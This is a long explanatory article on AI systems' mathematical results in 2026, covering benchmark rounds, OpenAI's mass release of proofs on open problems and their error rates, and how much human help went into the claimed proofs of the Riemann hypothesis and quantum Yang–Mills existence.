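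One of the problems involves several weighted coins. Each coin lands heads with probability p, and the weights add up to 1. The goal is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the coins showing heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. This fails for p = 0.4, for example. With three coins of equal weight, at least two must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

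Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set this problem, had proved the claim for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture from the 1980s. ProofCouncil missed the connection, but it found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the claim for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k. It also proved the claim for p = 2/k whenever k is at least 6, a result that seems to be new. The referees passed its solution. Two other systems claimed to have settled more, but they relied on lemmas that don't appear in the papers they cited. Referees found a counterexample to one of these lemmas. A slightly weaker version of another would settle a conjecture that is still open.

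The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Three mathematicians had spent four or five weeks on a problem about random processes, and one system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT had spent about two weeks, working a third of his time, on a problem in metric geometry. None of the four systems solved it, although ProofCouncil found some of Guth's ideas and reported that it hadn't reached the result.

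In the third round, in October, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, now using Astra along with other models, solved nine for $1,888. Known proofs could now run to 12 pages, and the organisers subtracted marks for wrong answers so that systems had a reason to leave a problem blank. First Proof (2026) reports that some system solved each of the ten, leaving aside faults in writing and citation. Every solution from the one system built on an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, contained major errors. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.)

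Ten problems are a small sample, and a different ten could easily change a score by two. The improvement since February is still large, and higher spending doesn't seem to explain it, since Astra solved more problems than its predecessor for less than a third of the cost. Citations also improved, but the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

### The unit distance problem

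Open problems, unlike those in First Proof, have no known solution. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many of them. AI developers like to test their models on his problems because they are usually easy to state and vary widely in difficulty. Early attempts rarely succeeded. In the run described above, Aletheia attempted 700 of them and solved 13 as Erdős meant them, or about 2%.

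On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a result on one of Erdős's best-known problems. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row, each 1 from the next, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A grid can do better if you count a different distance. Take the points whose coordinates are whole numbers and look for pairs that are 5 apart. Because 3² + 4² = 5², each point away from the edge has 12 others at this distance. Four lie straight along its row or column, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the whole grid to a fifth of its size turns every 5 into a 1, so there are now about 6n pairs. Other distances give even more pairs per point, but they need bigger grids. With the best choice for each n, the number of pairs is about

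n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, which means that the exponent must approach 1 however cleverly you place the points. The best limit anyone had proved was about n^(4/3), from 1984.

OpenAI's model proved Erdős wrong by showing that, for some fixed δ above 0, infinitely many n have an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The result is about growth at very large n, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹.

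The idea starts from the grid, where a point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, with i the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. Gaussian integers factor into primes much as ordinary whole numbers do, and 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying two of these factors, with repeats allowed, gives 3 + 4i, 5 or 3 − 4i, each at distance 5 from zero. Rotating these three points by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives the other nine of the 12 neighbours. The grid has many equal distances because 5 factors in this way.

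The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. It then used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they were relevant to points in the plane.

People did little of the mathematics. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose and was trying a collection of Erdős problems at the time, but didn't say in its announcement how many were in the collection.

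Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, called the result an outstanding achievement and believed that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But several of the experts OpenAI consulted told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically, because such proofs usually need new ideas that carry over to other problems. A counterexample can come from using existing tools in an unexpected place, as this one did. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought the AI had an advantage because it could keep working through long, treacherous arguments that would overwhelm a person.

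### The ten results of August 2026

In July, Alpöge, who would later release the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, used Claude Fable 5 to find another counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map. Checking an explicit counterexample takes only algebra, even if it was hard to find.

On August 1 OpenAI published ten more varied results from an early version of Astra. Some are again constructions or counterexamples, such as the first groups known not to be "sofic". A group is sofic, roughly, if finite systems can imitate it as closely as you like. Other results are general proofs. One gives a new limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions, where the general bound had stood since 1978, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems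 For $2,000* (2026). Such a proof has to cover every possible arrangement of the balls, so the complaint that AI only finds counterexamples no longer holds.

Two of the ten results together settle three questions posed by Erdős. One of these questions concerns a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. If there are enough points, some three of them must form a triangle with all its sides the same colour. For two colours, the minimum number of points is six. Erdős asked how quickly this minimum grows as k increases, and the model proved that it eventually outgrows 2ᵏ, 10ᵏ and any other fixed number raised to the power k.

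The model produced the arguments, staff used it to turn them into papers, and it then formalized each one in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions "to these problems" cost roughly $2,000. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, took this to mean less than $2,000 per result, while the Forbes report quoted on Slashdot gave it as the total for all ten. Either way, the figure excludes the cost of formalization and of attempts at any problems the model failed to solve.

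OpenAI didn't say how many problems it failed to solve. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. If the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about 50 times the advertised price. That would be $10,000 if the $2,000 covered all ten problems, and $100,000 if it covered only one. Even the higher figure might be cheap for a problem that nobody had made progress on for a decade.

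### Where these results fall on the five thresholds

The 2025 Olympiad results meet threshold 1, which is to solve contest problems within the contest's time limit. AlphaProof's 2024 result doesn't, because the system took longer than that limit. FrontierMath doesn't belong on the list, because a model can get full marks without proving anything.

To meet Threshold 2, a system must be able to prove, most of the time, a lemma that an expert would hand to a colleague. The public models of February fell well short, with two out of ten. By June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had reached five and ProofCouncil seven. October's nine out of ten looks like a pass, at least for lemmas with proofs of a dozen pages or less. An expert would still have to read each proof closely, because wrong proofs can look much like right ones.

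The unit distance result passes threshold 3, settling an open problem unaided, and the ten results of August show that it wasn't a fluke. None of this shows that AI has reached threshold 4, matching the best specialist in every field. First Proof has only about one problem per field in each round, and the failure on Guth's problem in June shows that a system can do well overall and still have gaps. Threshold 5 is a year's output for the whole profession, and ten theorems are far short of that. The October release is more relevant to threshold 5. In it, a model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

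### Contamination, computing and selection

It is harder to tell how much of each success was new mathematics, because a model may have seen the solution, or something very close to it, in training. Researchers call this contamination. Keeping a problem unpublished doesn't entirely prevent it. One First Proof problem in June, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a theorem he had already published about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and ProofCouncil reused his labels for points without citing him. Schwartz had expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve the problem fairly quickly. Mathematicians often adapt published proofs too, so the missing credit was a more serious fault than the adaptation.

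The amount of computing also varied between tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it. Epoch then tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical problems with its usual set-up. Some of the rise from 13% to 31% could therefore reflect longer thinking rather than a better model.

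The most serious problem with the results on open problems is that companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. Tao made this point in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite it in *FrontierMath Erdős* as a reason for building a controlled test. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and each of five AI models had to prove or disprove them in Lean, without human help and for at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

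That result is very different from the announcements, but the test is deliberately hard. Bloom picked the 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and left out everything that AI or anyone else had solved by August. The $300 had to cover both the idea and its Lean proof. Solving two of these problems is remarkable for a model that anyone could pay to use, though it failed on the other 66.

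## What happened when one model was given 4,000 open problems?

The October release is a much bigger test than Bloom's 68 problems, and unlike the August results, it included the number of problems the model tried. OpenAI posed about 4,000 and published papers on 372 of them, or about 9%. That is a very high rate for problems that experts had left unsolved, but it depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the problems and what it counted as a result.

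### The model and its output

OpenAI began training the model on August 28. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that a large group of agents running the model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By September 21, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The October release came 15 days later.

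The 372 results fill 722 manuscripts because many results take more than one paper. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 results in theoretical computer science that fill 73 papers, and 37 in combinatorics that fill 50. Most of the 372 results are general proofs, and Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples (21%).

Each result took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. At the top of the token range, all 372 results together would have used about 7.4 billion tokens. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used about 130 billion, so the typical October result took far fewer tokens. One exception is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure.

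These prices don't include failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI paid for almost 11 attempts per result, and each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

### The Unique Games conjecture

One of the computer science results is a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, which is about how well a computer can satisfy many conflicting demands. A unique game has many unknowns, each taking one of k values, and many constraints, each linking two unknowns. For each value of one linked unknown, only one value of the other satisfies the constraint.

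For a small example, take three unknowns x, y and z that can be 0, 1 or 2, and count in a circle, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are

y = x + 1, z = y + 1, x = z + 1

Starting from x = 0 gives y = 1 and z = 2, and the last constraint then gives x = 0 again, so all three constraints hold. If the last constraint is instead x = z + 2, going round the loop from any starting value gives a value one higher, so at most two of the three can hold.

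When all the constraints can be satisfied at once, a computer can find a solution quickly. It picks a value for one unknown, uses the constraints to work out all the others, and tries a different starting value if it reaches a contradiction. But this method fails if even 1% of the constraints conflict with the rest, because the computer can't identify the bad ones, and each one it uses spoils every value it works out afterwards.

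In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that no fast method can overcome this difficulty. Specifically, he conjectured that if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which you can satisfy at least 99% of the constraints from games in which you can satisfy at most 1%. The same should hold however close to 100% and 0% you set the two limits. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as a huge family of standard problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

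If the Unique Games conjecture were proved, computer scientists would know where to stop looking for better methods for many problems. Suppose you want to split the members of a network into two groups, with as many links as possible running between the groups. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but a fast method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number of links. Earlier proofs of hardness only ruled out guarantees above about 94%, which left open whether a better method could guarantee 90%. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more than about 87.8%, unless there are also fast methods for all those standard problems. The conjecture implies similar limits for many other problems.

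Fortnow's catalogue still listed the proof on October 7, the day after the release. It also quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". So a listing there doesn't show that experts have accepted a proof.

### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that could decide, for any polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on the work of three Americans, completed a proof that no such procedure exists. That left the question of whether a procedure could decide, for any polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues give the example y² = x³ − 2, which has the solutions x = 3, y = 5 and x = 129/100, y = 383/1000.

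The model's 62-page proof concludes that there is no procedure for fractions either. The obvious way to prove this is to reduce the new question to the old one, using an equation that contains x and some extra unknowns and has a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. Attaching a copy of this equation to every unknown in any other equation would force those unknowns to be whole numbers. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. But nobody could find such an equation, and the model's proof avoids the need for one.

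The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. One is about elliptic curves, a family of equations that includes y² = x³ − 2, and the other is about modularity, a property that was central to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both results as unconfirmed. Checking only the 62 pages is therefore not enough to confirm the theorem, because an error in either of the other two papers could invalidate the proof.

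### What counts as a result

The 372 results include both full solutions and partial progress. The percentages below come from Leech and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from them. The categories overlap because a counterexample can also be a full solution.

| Type of result | Approximate number | Share of 372 | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
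| Full solutions, according to OpenAI | 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases | 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

The success rate is 9% if any published progress counts, 6% if only full solutions count, and 4% if a result must have a complete Lean proof. The last figure is too strict a measure of what the model solved, because a correct proof may not have been formalized yet.

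It isn't always obvious what counts as a full solution. For example, mathematicians want to know the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. Seven are enough, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four aren't. According to the catalogue, one of the October results is that five aren't enough. This fully settles whether five colours are enough, but the original question is still open because the answer could be six or seven.

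### Why an earlier figure was five times as high

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, linking to a social media post by Elliot Glazer. The 45% probably comes from a chart OpenAI published with the Navier–Stokes proof. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news outlet, says the chart showed that the model's best pass rate on a selected set of open problems was nearly 48%, about three times GPT-6 Astra's best.

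The model was still in training when OpenAI published the chart, so it probably hadn't got worse by October. More likely, the 4,000 problems were harder on average than the selected set, or the model spent less time on each. Astra's scores show how much the problems and conditions can matter. It passed about 16% of OpenAI's selection, if the internal model passed 48%, but solved only 3% of Bloom's harder list under strict cost limits.

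Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems attracted little attention and eventually turned out to need only a modest effort. A long list of open problems may contain many such neglected problems. Suppose 600 of the 4,000 were neglected, and the model solved half of them but only 2% of the other 3,400. It would then have 300 + 68 = 368 results, almost the same as the actual number.

The model clearly solved some problems that were not neglected, though it may still have done much better on neglected ones. Leech and colleagues found that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems on a list of the most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18% of the list, twice the model's overall rate, and its rate on these problems would be higher still if OpenAI did not give it all 500. AI systems ranked the problems, so the list may not match what mathematicians would choose. But the mathematician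 Xiaolei Wu, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), looked through the section on group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) and found almost all the major open problems in his field.

### The other 3,600 problems

After the August results, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* suggested that the next test should use a list of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted. The October release only partly meets this standard. The total of about 4,000 problems gives an overall failure rate, but the published details mostly cover the successes, and only ten of those came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

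A full list of the failures, sorted by field, would help mathematicians see whether the model is weak in particular fields, such as geometry, or fails on a similar share of hard problems in all of them. It would also let them compare the next model with this one on the same problems. Without it, a later release with 800 results might reflect a better model, an easier set of problems or a larger one.

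The failures also matter because, as with Aletheia, even a good verifier misses some wrong proofs. Suppose the model wrote a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, and OpenAI's checks caught 99% of them. About 36 would still pass. Nearly all would be among the 216 or so results that had no complete Lean proof, so about one in six of those results would be wrong. The real share could be far lower, because the model may have reported failure on most of the unsolved problems instead of giving a wrong proof.

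### Errors in the first few days

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the cause was a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is another of the Millennium Prize Problems.

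By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs. They point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics, where a referee often finds a gap that the author can fill. The 17 affected proofs amount to about 2% of the manuscripts, but the true number could be a good deal higher, because this counts only the errors people found in four days, and hundreds of long technical papers take much longer to read.

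A mistake can also do more damage in a release like this than in an ordinary paper, because the manuscripts cite each other. Most came out on the same day, so nobody had time to check the earlier results before the model built on them. Human mathematicians also build on unpublished work, but usually on a smaller scale and with more time to talk to the people who wrote it.

### What specialists thought

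Proofs and Prompts, a blog about mathematics and AI, collected more than 100 reactions in the days after the release. Few people could have read many of the proofs by then, so the reactions are better evidence of how much the problems mattered than of whether the solutions are correct.

Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction" and called the results almost unbelievable. Wu had asked ChatGPT many times about one of the group theory problems, whether Thompson's group F has a property called amenability, without making progress. The release contained an answer, which was that it does not. Wu had expected something like this about a year later. He also noticed people on social media insisting that the problems solved in their own fields weren't important, and felt he had already passed that stage himself.

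Roman Sauer was impressed for a more specific reason. One of his favourite techniques replaces a geometric shape with a different kind of object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had developed it further in another. The model used the technique and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. As with the unit distance problem, the model found a use for an existing tool that people had missed. This is a large part of what good mathematicians do, but it doesn't show that the model could have invented the technique.

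Henry Wilton was much more critical, even though the release covered more than a dozen problems he cares about. After a quick look, he thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality", and he expected checking and understanding all the proofs to take months. Like Marcus, he objected that OpenAI hadn't shared its failure rates. He also complained, fairly, that it hadn't explained how it selected the problems.

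Wilton's larger complaint was about the effect on mathematicians. Open problems give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and he thought OpenAI was using them up for its own financial benefit, without naming authors or submitting the papers to journals. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would lose their reason to spend years learning the subject. OpenAI said it had used advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on how to release the results. It promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases, and said it would pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results.

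## How much of the best-known AI proofs was the work of people?

For most of the October results, people supplied little more than the question. Their contribution to three better-known proofs from the autumn of 2026 is harder to determine. Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A startup's system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

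### Four degrees of autonomy

A machine's autonomy on a problem depends on what people contribute between posing the question and receiving the proof. There are roughly four degrees:

1. Filling in details. A person has the main idea, and the machine works it out.
2. Collaboration. The person and the machine both contribute mathematical ideas.
3. Supervision. A person manages the work without adding any mathematics, for example by telling the machine to try again or choosing which attempt to continue.
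4. Working alone. A person poses the question and waits for the answer.

Supervising a model is hard to distinguish from collaborating with it. If a model has listed 50 approaches and a mathematician tells it to go back to the 31st, the mathematician may have made the most important decision without adding an idea.

A system can work autonomously without being original, because it can take its main ideas from published papers, as many good graduate students do. People also always help beforehand by training the model and building the software around it. That help affects who deserves credit, but it isn't help with the particular problem.

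### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Euler's product over the primes multiplies out to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. Raising each whole number in this sum to a power s gives the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … with s as a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and so corresponds to a point in the plane. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to every other point in the plane except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, all with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line called the critical line.

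The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the estimate given by a standard formula. For x = 10¹², there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x, whereas a zero off the line would cause far larger errors for some x. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which AI had already proved in October, is a weaker limit of the same kind. It places every non-trivial zero within 3/8 of the line, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). That allows errors of roughly x^(7/8), which for x = 10²⁴ is 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

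Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalized version that gives the same control over primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a broader family of statements, not all of which the proof covers.

### Stepanov's method

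Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's method, a way to prove an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The easier problem concerns equations in which you keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime p. Take y² = x³ + 1 with p = 7. One solution is x = 1, y = 3, because 9 and 2 leave the same remainder. There are 49 pairs of remainders, and each has about a one in seven chance of working, so you would expect about 7 solutions, but there are 11. The theorem is that, for equations of this type, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, about 5.3 here. The √p plays the same role as √x does for the primes.

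Stepanov constructed a nonzero polynomial that equals zero at the x-value of every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so this limits how many solutions there can be. A root of multiplicity m counts m times toward D, so the limit is much lower if the roots have high multiplicity. For example, (x − 1)³ has a root of multiplicity three at x = 1. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a root of multiplicity at least 10 at the x-value of every solution, the solutions have at most 100 different x-values. The hard part is raising the multiplicity without raising the degree just as fast.

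This doesn't carry over easily to the ordinary primes. You can detect multiplicity using derivatives, since (x − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 1. But whole numbers don't have derivatives, so it wasn't clear what could replace multiplicity.

### From October 6 to November 16

The timeline in Alpöge's four-page note starts with an AI result from another company, OpenAI, whose October release contained an argument based on a determinant (a single number calculated from a square table of numbers). Alpöge, a human mathematician, recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity and saw what it might lead to.

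Alpöge and Claude then worked in a simpler model setting. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying in the note that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas there, one of which was already new. The combination made a celebrated relative of the Riemann hypothesis very simple to prove. Alpöge next guided the work to the right real setting, where the same tricks might apply to the primes themselves.

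This setting involves automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into an automorphic form for another. Alpöge and Claude found a way to get a multiplicity of two, using a determinant that Alpöge had been looking for, and saw that more lifts would give more multiplicity. Claude then suggested chaining together √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

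*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, explains how the chains lead to the theorem:

1. The chains give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit holds throughout long ranges that run from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, for values of Y as large as you like.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above this limit somewhere in such a range. So there are no zeros to the right.
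3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. So there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge and Claude had the generalized hypothesis by November 16, 41 days after the October release, and Alpöge published the Lean proof four days later.

Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a chain of theta lifts. Alpöge's wording differs slightly. He writes that the model setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts" and credits Claude specifically with the length of the chain, though he also asks what else it could have been. A length of roughly √p is a natural guess for someone who knows Stepanov's method, where the best multiplicity is also roughly √p. Claude's larger contribution may have been working out the details in areas that Alpöge says he doesn't know well, including automorphic forms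 on the larger groups that the proof needs.

### Could Claude have done it alone?

Gary Marcus argued in November, with good reason, that the model could not have found the proof without Alpöge. Alpöge spotted the connection with Stepanov's method, brought the two ideas together and chose the real setting. These decisions guided the search, and without them a model might have tried many other approaches instead. He had also spent years preparing for this problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student.

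The main reply is that Alpöge himself credits Claude with the last part of the work. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and says it surprised him dozens of times. But this doesn't show that Claude could have started alone, so Marcus could accept everything Alpöge says about the finish. Alpöge could hardly have finished without Claude, at least not in six weeks. Maier reports that volunteers who unpacked the Lean archive counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that Alpöge openly admits he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

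An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do without Alpöge in the lead. In August, Claude was named as the author of a paper on the zeta function and credited with the entire argument. According to the paper's credits, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result afterwards. The result raised the share of non-trivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis.

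Alpöge may not account for the difference between 67.2% and 100%, because OpenAI's determinant argument wasn't available in August and Claude itself may have improved by November. It's also unclear from the word "guided" whether Sumner contributed mathematical ideas or just encouraged Claude to keep going.

Most of what is known about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denies that it was timed to help the company, and he had a strong motive to claim the credit for himself, because he had dreamed of this problem since childhood. Still, one participant's memory of an exhausting six weeks isn't a reliable record, and Claude compiled the timeline. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how much computing the work took or published the conversations that led to the proof.

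The proof also uses a great deal of older human mathematics. Rubinstein (2026) has posted a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that lists the published results the Lean proof uses. The guide still assumes thirteen statements without proof on the way to the main inequality. Rubinstein wrote it with help from AI models, so explaining the proof to people is now partly automated too.

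On the scale above, the Riemann proof is a collaboration, with the machine's share growing towards the end.

A person may eventually prove the hypothesis by a different route. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate 940-page manuscript, but Mowshowitz reported on November 25 that Masullo himself said it was far from ready and had a number of problems. If Masullo finishes it, it could show that people were already able to prove the hypothesis. Unfinished, it is very weak evidence of that, because so many attempts at this problem have failed.

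### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory of forces in 1954, and it became part of the foundation of particle physics. The "pure" version leaves out matter and describes only the carriers of a force, such as the gluons that hold the particles in an atomic nucleus together. Physicists have used the quantum version very successfully, but until 2026 nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

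Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the Millennium Prize problem, begins with the fact that a quantum particle has no definite path. A quantum field theory has to extend this to fields, which have a value at every point of space and time. Calculations with infinitely many points tend to give infinite answers. One common strategy is to replace space and time with a grid, where everything is finite, and then try to prove that the answers converge as the grid gets finer, which is extremely hard.

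The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", which means that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In late October OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the first part. The proof was 1,147 pages long, according to *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026).

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), their job was to understand and verify the proof, explain it to others, check which earlier work it used and decide how to release it. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired the committee, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official problem description, was a member.

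The committee accepted the proof in November, but its members had to do some of the mathematics first. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to fully establish that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

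Suppose someone proved only that some quantum field theory obeys a standard list of rules. The theorem would be correct but too weak, because much simpler theories, in which particles never affect each other, also obey those rules, so the proof wouldn't show that you had the right theory. Writing down exactly what to prove for a problem like this takes substantial expert work, so a person who is said to have "only posed the question" may have contributed a good deal of mathematics.

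Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier human work that the construction builds on. The missing credit makes the proof look more original than it is. Because the proof relies on that work, it is also weaker evidence of how AI would do on problems where people haven't already done the preparatory work. This reliance doesn't make the model less autonomous, because it may have used the earlier work without any help.

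It isn't clear how much OpenAI's staff guided the model. The company credits the model with the proof, but that would fit either a supervised model or one working alone. The committee was checking the mathematics and its attribution, which didn't require a record of how the model had found the proof. Early in November, for example, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics. No one can place this case on the scale with confidence unless OpenAI publishes its prompts and a list of any points where staff intervened.

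### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials because it would settle a question about quantum computers. The question concerns how many times a computer has to look at a long string of 0s and 1s to answer a yes-or-no question about it. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many bits at once. Quantum computers need exponentially fewer looks for some strings with a hidden pattern, and Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether the same could be true for random strings.

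If a quantum computer takes T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when you flip that bit, squared and averaged over all 16 inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02.

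The conjecture is that some bit always has a fairly large influence. If f stays between 0 and 1 and has degree d and variance v (a measure of how much its value varies), then at least one bit has an influence no smaller than a fixed power of v/d, regardless of the number of bits.

This lets an ordinary computer imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, works out which remaining bit is now the most influential, and repeats until none has much influence. By then f is nearly constant, so the computer can predict the answer without reading the rest. The number of bits it reads grows only like a power of T. So for yes-or-no questions about most random strings, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads.

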